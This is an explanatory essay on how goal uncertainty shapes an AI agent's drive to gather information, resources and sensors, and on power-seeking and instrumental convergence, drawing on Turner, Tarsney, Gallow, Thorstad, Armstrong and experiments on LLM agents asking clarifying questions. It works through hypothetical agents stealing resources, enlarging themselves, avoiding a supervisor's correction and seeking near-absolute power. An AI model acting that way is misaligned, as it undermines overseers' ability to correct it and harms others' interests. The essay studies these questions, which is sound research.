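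With a multiple of one, this rule works very well for the executor. After one reading for the library, changing the executor's mind would take two more readings and use 4 units, while committing now has an expected loss of 14, so it continues. Once the library is two ahead, changing its mind would take three readings and 6 units, but the expected loss is only about 4, so it stops. By the same calculation, it waits until the chapel is three ahead. This is the rule that averages 89.5.

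In further experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the agent moved through small mazes for 4,096 episodes. One maze was a corridor with a fork near the end. The agent had to walk down the corridor whatever it wanted, so knowing the rewards there couldn't change its route, and only the two squares beyond the fork were worth observing. Methods that separately estimated the value of knowing each reward did best in this maze. In a chain with a reward only at the far end, they made too many observations and did worse than simpler methods. When the fee for observing was high, an agent that never observed rewards did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues warn that these tests don't rigorously establish how strong the methods are.

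### What delay uses up

Learning takes time as well as resources, and the stock may shrink while the agent learns. Let $V_0$ be the expected utility of acting now and $V_n$ the expected utility of acting after $n$ free readings with the stock intact. Learning first is better if the share of the stock lost to delay is less than

$$1 - \frac{V_0}{V_n}$$

One reading therefore justifies losing up to 25% of the stock, since 80 × 0.75 = 60. Five readings justify losing up to 36%, and perfect knowledge up to 40%. With a hedge of 90, even perfect knowledge justifies losing only 10%.

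Whether a delay is acceptable depends on the share of the stock that disappears in the meantime and any chance that the opportunity to act disappears too, not on the delay's length. An agent may be fine waiting a century if the money is safely invested, but even a week may be too long if the building is about to collapse. A goal that gives less weight to later results has the same effect as a shrinking stock.

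### When waiting can replace size

This gives a way to price self-enlargement. Suppose the stock shrinks by 3% in each step of time, and the executor has one sensor that delivers one free reading per step. Three readings are then the best number to fix in advance:

$$89.6 \times 0.97^3 \approx 81.8$$

With four more sensors, the executor could take five readings in a single step and get 94.2 × 0.97 = 91.4. It would give up to about 10.5 units of its stock for the extra sensors, since the remaining 89.5 units would then yield 81.8. If both the small and the large executor can keep taking readings for as long as it helps, the small one gets about 86.5 and the large one about 95.2, so the small one would give at most about 9 units for the sensors.

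If the stock doesn't shrink, the executor doesn't buy extra sensors. It takes five readings in five steps and then knows exactly as much as the larger executor would have known after one step. Its uncertainty is the same as before and the value of perfect information is still 40, but it can wait for the readings instead of enlarging itself.

Very fast shrinkage also removes the motive. In the fixed-number version, with the larger executor acting after one step, the amount the agent would give up for the extra sensors rises to 15 units when the stock shrinks by between about 6% and 25% a step. At those rates the small executor can justify only one reading before acting. At 30% it acts at once, and would give up 9 units for the sensors. Above about 36% it would give up nothing, because even five readings in one step arrive too late. The motive to grow in order to learn is therefore strongest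 when there is time for some learning but not much.

Waiting can make up for a slower processor or for fewer sensors of a kind the agent already has. A slow executor will eventually finish adding up the receipts. But waiting won't help an executor that can't read the notary's register, and it can't replace missing memory. An executor that can remember only its latest reading is stuck at 80 no matter how many readings it takes. It may need only a little more memory, since the rule of stopping at a lead of two requires remembering only whether one building is ahead and which one. But an executor without room for the concept of a hammerbeam wouldn't learn which building to fund, no matter how long it watched the two roofs.

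Before concluding that an agent unsure of its goals will seek more equipment, an assessor should ask why the agent can't take longer with what it has.

### A stock the size of the reachable universe

An agent may lose a great deal by waiting if its stock of resources is everything it could ever reach. The expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies beyond the reach of anything leaving Earth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the part that we can still influence the "affectable universe". It contains about 20 billion galaxies.

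Each year of delay brings the edge of the affectable universe, now about 16.5 billion light years away, about one light year closer. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost is three times as large as for the radius, or about one part in 5.5 billion. That amounts to between three and four galaxies a year. Stars also burn fuel during the delay, but a star like the Sun takes about 10 billion years to use up its supply.

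Even counting both losses, a million years of study would use up less than 0.05% of the stock. An agent that is 60% confident in one goal for the whole affectable universe and 40% confident in another could spend more than a billion years finding out which is right and still expect to do better than if it acted now.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argues that for every year we delay settling space, an enormous number of worthwhile lives never happen. He still concludes that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, because the probability that settlement happens at all matters most.

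For the same reason, the danger of losing the stock is a better argument against long study than the expansion of space is. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance per century of losing everything, through an accident or to a rival, and acting would end that danger. The expected yearly loss is about one part in 10,000, hundreds of thousands of times larger than the physical losses. Gaining perfect knowledge would still justify waiting about 5,000 years. An agent that discounted later results by 3% a year would be much less patient, and would be in the same position as the executor with the shrinking stock.

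These figures imply that a small agent with a secure claim on the affectable universe would gain almost nothing, relative to what it owns, by learning faster. Yet finishing four years sooner would save about fifteen galaxies, so it would be worth using up several of them on equipment to do so. Those several galaxies are a tiny share of what the agent owns, but they would still allow an enormous amount of self-enlargement.

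### Irreversible acts

So far the executor has had only one chance to act and couldn't take the grant back. If it could move the money later, it might do better to act before learning. Suppose it will see the notary's register in one step, and waiting until then loses 3% of the stock. The executor could make the library grant today and, if the register favoured the chapel, move the money at a loss of 10 units. On average it would get 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96, slightly less than the 97 it would get by waiting. Acting at once would be better if moving the money lost less than 7.5 units.

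In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general point using the choice of whether to develop wild land. A developer can build on preserved land later, but nobody can restore the wilderness once it is gone. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has extra value that a calculation using only today's average estimates leaves out. This holds even for someone who is neutral about risk.

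Turner shows how much it matters whether an agent can learn before its acts become irreversible. He scales regret to run from 0 for the best attainable result to 1 for the worst, and calls this proportional regret. Suppose the agent's candidate goals include a reward function and its opposite. A policy that loses a share $x$ of the attainable value under one loses $1 - x$ under the other. One of these losses must be at least half, so without learning, no policy can guarantee a loss below 50%.

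The executor can do a little better than that, because its two goals aren't exact opposites. Its hedge yields 55 under either goal, a proportional regret of 45%.

Learning can remove most of this loss, but only if the agent still has somewhere to go. In one of Turner's examples, the agent's first move takes it permanently into one of two states, and its candidate goals disagree about which is better. Telling it the right goal afterwards is no use, and its worst-case regret is 100%. Suppose instead that a supervisor corrects the agent after $t$ steps, and that until then it can always return to its starting point within $k$ steps. Its worst-case proportional regret is then at most

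$$1 - \gamma^{t+k}$$

If future rewards are discounted by 3% a step ($\gamma = 0.97$), the correction comes after three steps, and getting back takes two more, the worst-case loss is about 14%. Turner acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume a supervisor who can install the best policy for any goal, and that an agent might try to avoid correction.

### Learning while acting

An agent can usually learn and act at the same time. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, remark that nobody would want a household robot that had to learn how they like their walls painted before it would bake a cake. The robot should be useful now while keeping open the options that later evidence might favour.

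*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) works out the best balance for an agent that has the same chance of learning its true reward function at every step. Until it learns, the agent should balance the average reward over its candidates against its power, meaning how well it could do on average from its current position once it knew which reward function was right. The chance of learning sets the balance. An agent that expects an answer soon has more reason to be well placed for it, and less reason to collect rewards that may turn out to be worthless. (Being well placed may involve holding resources, but that is a reason to hold them for later use and not to learn with them.)

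Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a simple method for keeping options open in a small simulated kitchen. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but her past choices suggest she prefers cake. A robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it can't reverse any step. If cake and toast are the only serious possibilities, the robot should make the dough, which both need, and then wait. If she might also want pasta, it should leave the flour as it is.

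For each action, their method calculates how much less the robot could achieve under each candidate goal than if it did nothing. It ignores any increases and averages the reductions. The robot then picks the action with the highest expected value minus a penalty proportional to this average. Earlier methods built the penalty into the reward function, which discouraged entire plans with a large impact. Applying the penalty to each action as it comes up lets the robot start such a plan and pause just before the step that would close off an option.

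The experiments compared seven ways of combining the two sources of evidence about Alice's wishes. When the candidates were cake and toast, the results depended partly on the relative size of the two rewards, and the robot could go straight on to make toast if that reward was much larger. The choice of a common scale therefore affects caution as well as the value of information. Two methods that gave the two behaviours roughly equal weight were the least prone to this, though they sometimes left the robot doing nothing when it should have made the dough. The results support keeping options open, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test whether the robot would ask Alice for the missing information once it had paused.

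### When AI agents ask about the goal

More recent experiments study AI agents that can ask the user questions. These agents use language models to carry out long tasks with software tools, often on incomplete instructions. Much like telephoning the notary, asking the user lets an agent learn its goal without enlarging itself. The main drawback is that it takes up the user's time.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. They gave agents 84 tasks with a piece of information missing and supplied it at different points, from 10% to 90% of the number of actions the same model typically needed with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed it was missing.

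The clearest results came from short tool-using tasks that left out what the user wanted the agent to produce. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent learned the goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| From the start | 80% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 39% |
| 90% | 39% |
| Never | 40% |

By 30% of the way through, three quarters of the benefit had gone. Gulati and colleagues explain this by how much of the agent's work already depends on a guess. If $C(t)$ is the share of its actions up to time $t$ that depend on the missing information, the value of learning it then is at most

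$$VOI(0)\,(1 - C(t))$$

where $VOI(0)$ is its value at the outset. Information about which data to use kept its value for longer, perhaps because fewer steps depended on it and the agents could partly work it out by exploring.

This result comes from 18 combinations of task and model, and it did not appear in the other two sets of tasks. In code repair, learning the goal helped at every point tested. The success rate was 86% when the agent learned it early and 71% when it learned it 90% of the way through, compared with 46% when it never did. In simulated office work, the agents succeeded so rarely even with full instructions that timing made no measurable difference. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but most of the paper's figures contradict this. Learning the goal early is safer, but how quickly an answer loses its value depends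 on how hard it is for the agent to change course.

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of the office tasks in which three models from 2025 could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These questions would be late for the short tool-using tasks, but the timing of goal information made no clear difference in the office tasks, so the sessions don't show that asking late did any harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less often and later than GPT-5.2 but succeeded more often, 11% of the time against 3%.

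An agent could improve on this behaviour by calculating whether a question is worth asking. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, and aims for questions that also improve the agent's later use of its tools. Both parts are necessary, because a question can reduce uncertainty without changing what the agent does, as the executor's first reading does with a hedge of 90.

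*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) implements the decision rule in an agent. The agent estimates how likely the user is to want each possible thing, simulates the answers to each possible question, and calculates how much asking would raise its expected utility. It asks the question with the largest gain if that gain exceeds a fixed penalty for the user's effort, and otherwise it acts. In one test, the agent had to identify either an animal, for a reward of 1, or a patient's disease, for a reward of 10. With the same penalty per question, it asked more questions about the disease, where a mistake mattered more.

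Dong and colleagues compared this rule with several simpler ones, such as asking until the model reports enough confidence. They tuned the simpler rules separately for each charge but left this one untuned. In a version of the guessing test using Gemini 2.5 Flash, it still scored highest at low and moderate charges. At 0.05 per question it scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored lower than the best alternative, 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0.

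The agent must have lost at high charges because it overestimated what the answers would be worth. Looking only one question ahead doesn't explain the losses, since that error makes an agent ask too little. Dong and colleagues found that the models' credences were less reliable for diseases than for animals, which may partly explain the overestimates. With accurate estimates, the same rule would never do worse on average than asking nothing, however high the charge.

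## Separate this motive from other reasons to grow

An agent that knows exactly what it wants may still acquire compute and sensors, because they help it get what it wants. An executor that knows from the valid will that the money is for the library might still buy surveying instruments before paying for a new roof. So growth alone is not evidence that an agent is trying to learn its goal.

### Compare the agent with a twin that knows its goal

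The subtraction test compares the agent with an imaginary twin that knows its true goal and is otherwise the same. The assessor works out how much each would gain from the same resource, then subtracts the twin's gain from the agent's. The assessor doesn't know which goal the twin has, so the twin's gain is an average over the candidate goals, weighted by the agent's credences. In the running example, the twin gets 100 from its stock under either goal.

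| Offer | Gain to the uncertain agent | Gain to the informed twin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the stock | 60 (from 60 to 120) | 100 (from 100 to 200) | −40 |
| Perfect knowledge of the goal | 40 (from 60 to 100) | 0 | 40 |
| Both | 140 (from 60 to 200) | 100 (from 100 to 200) | 40 |

Doubling the stock is worth less to the uncertain agent because it would also spend the extra units on act A, which has a 40% chance of achieving nothing. Goal uncertainty by itself therefore weakens the agent's desire for plain resources.

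But the two wants reinforce each other. Together the offers are worth 140, 40 more than the sum of their separate values. Perfect knowledge is worth 40 to an agent with 100 units and 80 to an agent with 200. Doubling the stock is worth 60 before the agent learns its goal and 100 afterwards. So an agent that expects to learn its goal has more reason to gather resources than one that expects to stay unsure of it.

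The uncertain agent's weaker wish for resources shows up only if it must give up something that matters equally under either goal. If doubling the stock brought a penalty of 80 in utility under both goals, the twin would accept and the uncertain agent would refuse. If they had to give up units of the stock instead, both would give up as much as half to double the rest, because doubt about the goal reduces the value of the units lost and the units gained equally.

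Much real equipment both makes an agent's acts more effective and tells it about its goal. Suppose a computer would make every act yield 10% more and would also deliver one reading that is right with probability 0.8. The uncertain agent would go from 60 to 88 and the twin from 100 to 110, so the uncertain agent would gain 18 more. That difference is the overall effect of goal uncertainty on how much the agent wants the computer, but it understates the motive to learn. Without the reading, the uncertain agent would gain only 6 from the computer, so the reading accounts for 22 of its gain of 28. An assessor who wants to isolate the motive to learn should also ask how much the agent would want the same equipment if it revealed nothing about the goal.

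### Gathering resources before the answer arrives

Armstrong has described an agent that shows how much the wish for resources can differ from the wish to learn. The agent values either $u$, which might be the number of paperclips, or the opposite, $-u$, with a 50% chance of each. It will discover which from a future observation that it can't influence, such as a fact about a distant galaxy whose light hasn't arrived yet.

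For now, making a paperclip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so the agent is indifferent between making paperclips and destroying them. But suppose 100 units of stock can make or destroy 100 paperclips. Once the agent learns which it wants, it will gain 100 utility either way. Doubling its stock today is therefore worth another 100, the same as for an otherwise identical agent that already knows its goal.

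The value of perfect information is also 100, because the agent's expected payoff would be zero without the answer. Yet the agent would give up nothing to get the answer, because it will learn it anyway. A better telescope would help only if it brought the answer sooner and the agent was losing something by waiting. This agent gathers resources to be able to serve whichever goal it turns out to have, not to learn which goal that is.

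Its interests are still rather narrow. It would fight for the presidency of a committee that sets the world's number of paperclips but ignore the committee for staples. Armstrong's purer version spreads its credence over all sorts of utility functions, giving each the same credence as its opposite. He suggested using such an agent as a yardstick for how much other agents accumulate, and mixing some of its motivation into an agent that will switch goals later, so that the latter doesn't throw away things its next goal will need.

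The balance between average reward and power in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* covers this case too. If the agent can learn nothing about its reward function until someone reveals it at step $t$, for free, the expected value of its policy is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}(s_t)\Big]$$

where $s_i$ is the state at step $i$, $\bar R$ and $\gamma$ are the average reward function and the discount, as before, and

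$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V_R^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from state $s$ if it knew that $R$ was right. If the average reward is the same in every state, as it is for Armstrong's agent, the first term doesn't affect the choice, and the best policy is to have as much power as possible when the agent learns which reward function is right. A taxi driver without a fare does something similar by waiting within easy reach of many likely passengers. If the agent never learns which reward function is right, the second term disappears, and Armstrong's agent has no reason to gather anything.

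Economists have studied the same motive as a taste for larger menus. Someone who isn't sure whether they will want steak or salad tonight may prefer a restaurant that serves both. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed that one can explain such choices as those of a person who is uncertain about their future tastes. Sadowski writes the value of a menu $M$ as

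$$V(M) = \sum_s \mu(s)\,\max_{x \in M} u_s(x)$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the weight on taste $s$ and $u_s$ is the utility function that goes with it. In the running example, a menu with only the library grant is worth 60, one with only the chapel grant is worth 40, and one with both is worth 100. The formula assumes that the person will know their taste by the time they order. An agent that pays to keep both grants available therefore shows that it expects to know more later, but not that it would do anything to find out.

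An agent's choices between menus can still reveal much about its uncertainty about its future preferences. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) found that with richer menus, the set of future preferences the agent seems to have in mind is essentially unique. Ahn and Sarver combined choices of menus with later choices from them to identify when an agent correctly anticipates its tastes and when it completely overlooks some of them. An agent that overlooks a possible goal will undervalue both flexibility and learning.

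### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power in a way that covers both information and resources. An agent's position determines the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that it could bring about through its choice of strategy. The agent has more power if this set is larger.

Tarsney imagines an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goal except that it has one. The observer treats the agent's utility function as a random draw that favours no outcome over any other and allows every pattern of utilities except complete indifference. Tarsney then proves what such an agent would choose under four definitions of "larger".

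| One position gives more power than another if | An agent with a random goal |
|---|---|
| its set contains all of the other's lotteries and more | is more likely than not to choose it |
| its set extends beyond the other's in every direction | is almost certain to choose it |
| its set contains the other's and more, once we relabel the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
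| its set extends beyond the other's in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | is more likely than not to choose it |

For the simplest definition, the proof is that the agent's favourite option in the smaller set is still available in the larger one, and some utility functions rank one of the added options higher.

Free information counts as power because an agent can ignore it and keep every lottery it already had. General resources such as money, energy and compute count because they raise the chance of success in whatever the agent attempts, although Tarsney admits this idealises them quite a bit.

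For an agent unsure of its goal, this depends on how we describe the outcomes, as the executor's case shows. The executor can set its chance of funding the right building anywhere from 40% to 60% by choosing one of the two grants or picking between them at random. With the notary's register, it can set that chance anywhere from 0 to 100%. But if the outcomes specified only which building got the money, the register would add no power, since the executor can already fund either one. The outcomes have to include the uncle's wishes because the executor's goal depends on them.

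Information and resources both enlarge the set, so evidence that an agent seeks power in Tarsney's sense doesn't show which of the two it wants. An assessor still needs the subtraction test.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of an agent with a random goal. Suppose one option lets an agent rule out any one of ten outcomes and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. If nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, the agent does better to rule out the bad one, for an expected value of 1 instead of 11/12. If one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0, it does better to make the good one more likely, for an expected value of 1/4 instead of 1/9. Someone who doesn't know how many of the outcomes the agent values can't predict which option it will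 choose.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the two definitions that don't relabel outcomes will rarely rank them. Tarsney thinks the results are more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Almost any agent that maximises expected utility would want such power, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would require a large sacrifice.

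An agent that is unsure of its own goal does not share the observer's problem of missing rankings. It has definite credences in definite candidate goals, so it can compare any two options by their expected utility. An observer who knew those credences could do the same.

### Whose uncertainty is it?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the same POWER formula to show that, in many environments, most reward functions make it best to keep a range of options open. But the paper averages over what it calls "our prior beliefs" about the agent's reward function. Only the observer is uncertain about that function, while the agent optimises a single settled one. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, the agent is uncertain about its own reward function.

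The typical error at this step is to confuse these two situations. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) at one point describes the probabilities in Turner and colleagues' model as agents' credences, although his objections don't depend on this.

Suppose an agent can go through one door to prize X, or through another to a room where it can choose between prizes Y and Z. The three prizes' utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, a single prize is worth 1/2, the better of two 2/3, and the best of three 3/4.

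| The agent | Door it takes | Most it would give up to know its goal before choosing a door |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its goal, but the observer doesn't | The room with two prizes, with probability 2/3 | 0 |
| Is unsure, but will learn its goal for free once it is through a door | The room with two prizes, always | 1/12 |
| Is unsure, and will learn its goal only if it pays now | Either, if it doesn't pay | 1/4 |

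An observer who sees an agent enter the room with two prizes can't tell whether it already knows its goal, will learn it anyway, or won't learn it without giving something up. Only an agent that is unsure of its goal would give something up to learn it, and it would give up the most if it had no other way to find out. An agent that will learn its goal anyway seeks options more reliably than one that already knows it, but has only a weak motive to seek the answer. A proof that most goals favour keeping options open therefore doesn't show that an agent will give up anything to discover its goal.

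### From what would help to what an agent will do

Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Knowledge about a goal can likewise be useful to have without being worth pursuing.

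Gallow also doubts that random goals favour self-enlargement. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random, and asks what an observer should expect her to do. In any single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. In some larger or longer decisions, Gallow finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or allow more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards resources or cognitive enhancement. If anything, enhancement seems to leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what she will choose once she is cleverer.

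The bias towards later choices can favour a dangerous option over a safe one. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends a game, or play Russian roulette and get the same two options again if she survives. If her desires are random, then other things equal, she is more likely to play the first round than to take the safe option, because far more of her possible plans begin that way.

Gallow and Tarsney differ partly over what counts as an outcome. Tarsney lets an agent reach the same outcome by different routes, so one set of lotteries can contain another. Gallow allows Sia to care about the route itself. If the outcome includes the route, no two options lead to the same outcome, and only the definitions that relabel outcomes could still rank the options. When someone asked Gallow about a case where two of his biases pulled in opposite directions, he replied that he had no idea which would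 be stronger. He also said that objections should target how he spreads probabilities over desires. One weak point is his assumption that how much Sia likes one possible world is no guide to how much she likes another, since real agents usually value very similar worlds about equally.

His doubts about enhancement are weaker for an agent that is unsure of its own goals. The executor can't predict which building it will fund after reading the register, but it can predict that it will fund the right one. Its spending looks less predictable to an observer, even though it is more predictable by the executor's own standard of funding the right building.

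Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. He separates both from the much stronger claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. As an example, he says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

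Thorstad also objects to arguments that count goals. Turner and colleagues support their claims about "most" goals by swapping the rewards that a reward function assigns to different states. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, not swapped versions of them. An agent that values being shut down above everything else will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it resist. It also could not easily have had the rearranged values if it had a reasonable capacity to learn values and reasonable training. This is a strong objection to counting goals to predict how an agent with a settled goal will behave. It doesn't apply to an agent that gives real credence to several arrangements, because those alternatives affect its choices.

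Thorstad's other example is Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Counting options suggests that most agents would want to enter. If they would, designers have an easy way to keep dangerous agents harmless. If they wouldn't, counting options is a poor guide to what agents do. An agent that is unsure of its goal gains from extra options only if its candidate goals rank them differently, so the many states in Dreamland add nothing if no candidate goal distinguishes between them.

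Whether an uncertain agent steals still depends on how large a loss its candidate goals assign to theft. Suppose both candidate goals in the running example count a theft as a loss of 120. Stealing another 100 units would leave the twin with 200 − 120 = 80 instead of 100, and the uncertain agent with 120 − 120 = 0 instead of 60, so both refuse. If they could also steal the notary's register along with the units, the twin would still refuse, but the uncertain agent would get 80 instead of 60, so it would steal. The uncertain agent would refuse this larger theft too if both goals counted it as a loss of more than 140.

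## Work out how spending on information grows with the stakes

So far the executor has had 100 units to spend. In a larger estate, funding the wrong building wastes more, so it makes sense for the executor to do more to find out which is right. How much more depends on how quickly its error falls as it gathers evidence. If the stakes are a hundred times larger, it may need only about twenty more readings, or forty times as many as before.

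Each reading here reduces the executor's utility by a fixed 2. Subtracting the 2 from the stock instead, as before, gives the same best numbers of readings.

### A short list of goals

As before, each reading points to the right building with probability 0.8, and the executor follows the majority. The executor never does best by stopping at an even number of readings.

| Stakes | Best number of readings | Chance of choosing wrongly | Expected loss from that | Spent on readings |
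|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5.8% | 5.8 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 0.097% | 9.7 | 42 |
| 1,000,000 | 41 | 0.00084% | 8.4 | 82 |

The executor picks the wrong building when most of its readings are wrong, most likely by a narrow majority. Each series of $n$ readings that is half right and half wrong has probability $(0.8 \times 0.2)^{n/2} = 0.4^n$. There are roughly $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ such series, so the chance of error falls approximately as $0.8^n$.

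Call the factor $\rho$, the stakes $S$ and the price $c$, and write the chance of error as $K\rho^n$, where $K$ sets its scale. The executor wants to minimise $SK\rho^n + cn$, and the best $n$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(SK\,|\ln\rho|\,/\,c\right)}{|\ln \rho|}$$

Multiplying the stakes by 100 therefore adds $\ln 100 / |\ln 0.8|$, or about 20.6 readings, however large the stakes already were. The increases in the table, 16 and 20, are a little smaller because the $\sqrt{n}$ makes the error fall slightly faster than $0.8^n$.

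For readings that are right with probability $p$, $\rho$ is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which equals the accuracy at $p = 0.8$ only by coincidence. With 90% accuracy, $\rho$ is 0.6 and a hundredfold increase in the stakes adds 9 readings. With 60% accuracy, $\rho$ is 0.98 and the same increase adds about 226.

Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, proved that demand grows this way in any problem with finitely many possible facts and acts, provided the readings are independent and none is conclusive. At low prices, the number of readings an agent buys is roughly $\ln c / \ln \rho$. Low prices and high stakes have the same effect, because only the ratio $S/c$ matters. (Their sharper formula, which is accurate to within one reading, excludes evidence that shifts the log odds in equal steps, as the executor's readings do. The logarithmic growth still holds.)

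With more than two candidate goals, each pair has its own $\rho$. Moscarini and Smith showed that the pair that is hardest to tell apart eventually determines the demand for information. Adding a single goal that is hard to distinguish from another can therefore raise demand far more than adding a hundred that the evidence easily rules out. If the uncle might also have favoured the school, and the readings separated it from the chapel with a $\rho$ of 0.98, each hundredfold increase in the stakes would add about 226 readings instead of 21. An assessor should first merge any goals that call for the same act.

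Their law assumes that the agent fixes the number of readings in advance. If the executor decides as it goes, demand for readings still grows logarithmically with the stakes, but more slowly. With stakes of 1,000,000, the executor can stop when one building is nine readings ahead. This takes 15 readings on average instead of 41, and the executor picks the wrong building about four times in a million. Each further hundredfold increase in the stakes adds 5.5 readings on average.

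If a conclusive source is available, demand for information need not grow with the stakes. Once the executor has seen the notary's register, it has no use for more evidence, however large the estate is.

### An unknown weight

Suppose instead that the uncle wanted the library and the chapel to share the money but didn't write down the proportions. Each friend remembers the library's share with an independent error that has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.3$. The executor divides the money according to the average of their answers.

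Assume that the loss is $S$ times the square of the error in the share. This is a natural approximation when utility has a smooth peak at the right division, because small errors then do very little harm. The average of $n$ readings has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the executor minimises

$$\frac{S\sigma^2}{n} + cn, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad n = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{S}{c}}$$

With a continuous weight, stakes 100 times larger call for 10 times as many readings. At stakes of 10,000, the executor takes 21 readings, the same as with the short list. At 1,000,000, it takes 212, compared with 41 for the short list. The difference arises because the executor soon becomes almost certain of having exactly the right goal when the list is short, whereas some error always remains in a continuous weight, and halving that error takes four times as many readings.

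*A Broad and General Sequential Sampling Scheme* (Hu and Zhuang, 2022) traces this calculation to the statistician Herbert Robbins in 1959. At the best $n$, the agent spends as much on readings as it still expects to lose through error. The formula requires $\sigma$, which a real agent may not know. Robbins proposed estimating $\sigma$ from the readings so far and stopping once $n$ reaches the value the formula gives for that estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and readings are cheap, not knowing $\sigma$ adds only about half the price of one reading to the total expected loss.

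The agent's existing knowledge works like readings it has already taken, so it reduces the number of new readings by a fixed amount but doesn't change how that number grows with the stakes.

### Two acts that may be almost equally good

An agent choosing between only two acts still faces a continuous question, because one act may be better than the other by any amount. In *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, Chick, Li and Hong (2026) analyse a choice between an option worth 0 and one of unknown value. Each measurement of the unknown value is noisy, and choosing the worse option loses the difference in value between the two.

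One of their methods is to choose the number of readings that minimises the worst-case total loss. If the difference could be arbitrarily small, this number grows in proportion to the stakes raised to the power 2/3, so a hundredfold increase in the stakes requires about 22 times as many readings. If the difference has a known minimum, the number eventually grows logarithmically, as it does for the short list.

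An agent with credences about the difference can minimise its average loss instead. In one of their examples, cutting the price per reading to an eighth raises the best number of readings from 207 to 594, a factor of 2.9, which is close to the 2.8 that a square-root law predicts. The number grows more slowly than in the worst case because small differences, which are the hard cases, are rare. After $n$ readings, the agent is still likely to choose wrongly only if the difference is smaller than about a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$. The probability of such a small difference is also proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the average loss falls as $1/n$.

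Deciding as it goes when to stop taking readings helps this agent too. In the same example, it needs 119 readings on average instead of 207, and its total expected loss falls by more than half.

### Goals with a great deal of detail

Some goals are too complicated to summarise in one number. Suppose the expected loss after $n$ readings is $SKn^{-a}$, where $a$ is a positive number that is smaller when learning is slower. The agent minimises $SKn^{-a} + cn$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

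$$aSK\,n^{-a-1} = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \left(\frac{aSK}{c}\right)^{1/(1+a)}$$

For the unknown weight, $a = 1$ and $K = \sigma^2$, while the worst case in Chick and colleagues' problem has $a = 1/2$. If $a = 0.25$, the exponent is 0.8, so an agent should take about 40 times as many readings when the stakes are 100 times larger.

A value of $a = 0.25$ is quite realistic. Suppose the uncle left money for many projects, and the right amount for each depends on six features, such as the project's size and whom it helps. The executor groups similar projects and averages the readings in each group. If a group spans a width $h$ along every feature, treating its members alike adds a squared error of about $h^2$. There are about $1/h^6$ groups, so each gets about $nh^6$ of the $n$ readings, and noise adds a squared error of about $1/(nh^6)$. The two errors are equal when $h = n^{-1/8}$,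 and the total is then about $n^{-1/4}$. In general, $d$ features give $a = 2/(d+2)$. Learning is faster if the right amount varies very smoothly or if most of the features don't matter.

The table compares the three kinds of goal at a price of 2. For the detailed goal, $a$ is 0.25 and $K$ is 0.5, so the agent expects to lose half the stakes if it acts after one reading.

| Stakes | Short list: readings | Share of stakes spent | Unknown weight: readings | Share spent | Detailed goal: readings | Share spent |
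|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10% | 2 | 4% | 4 | 8% |
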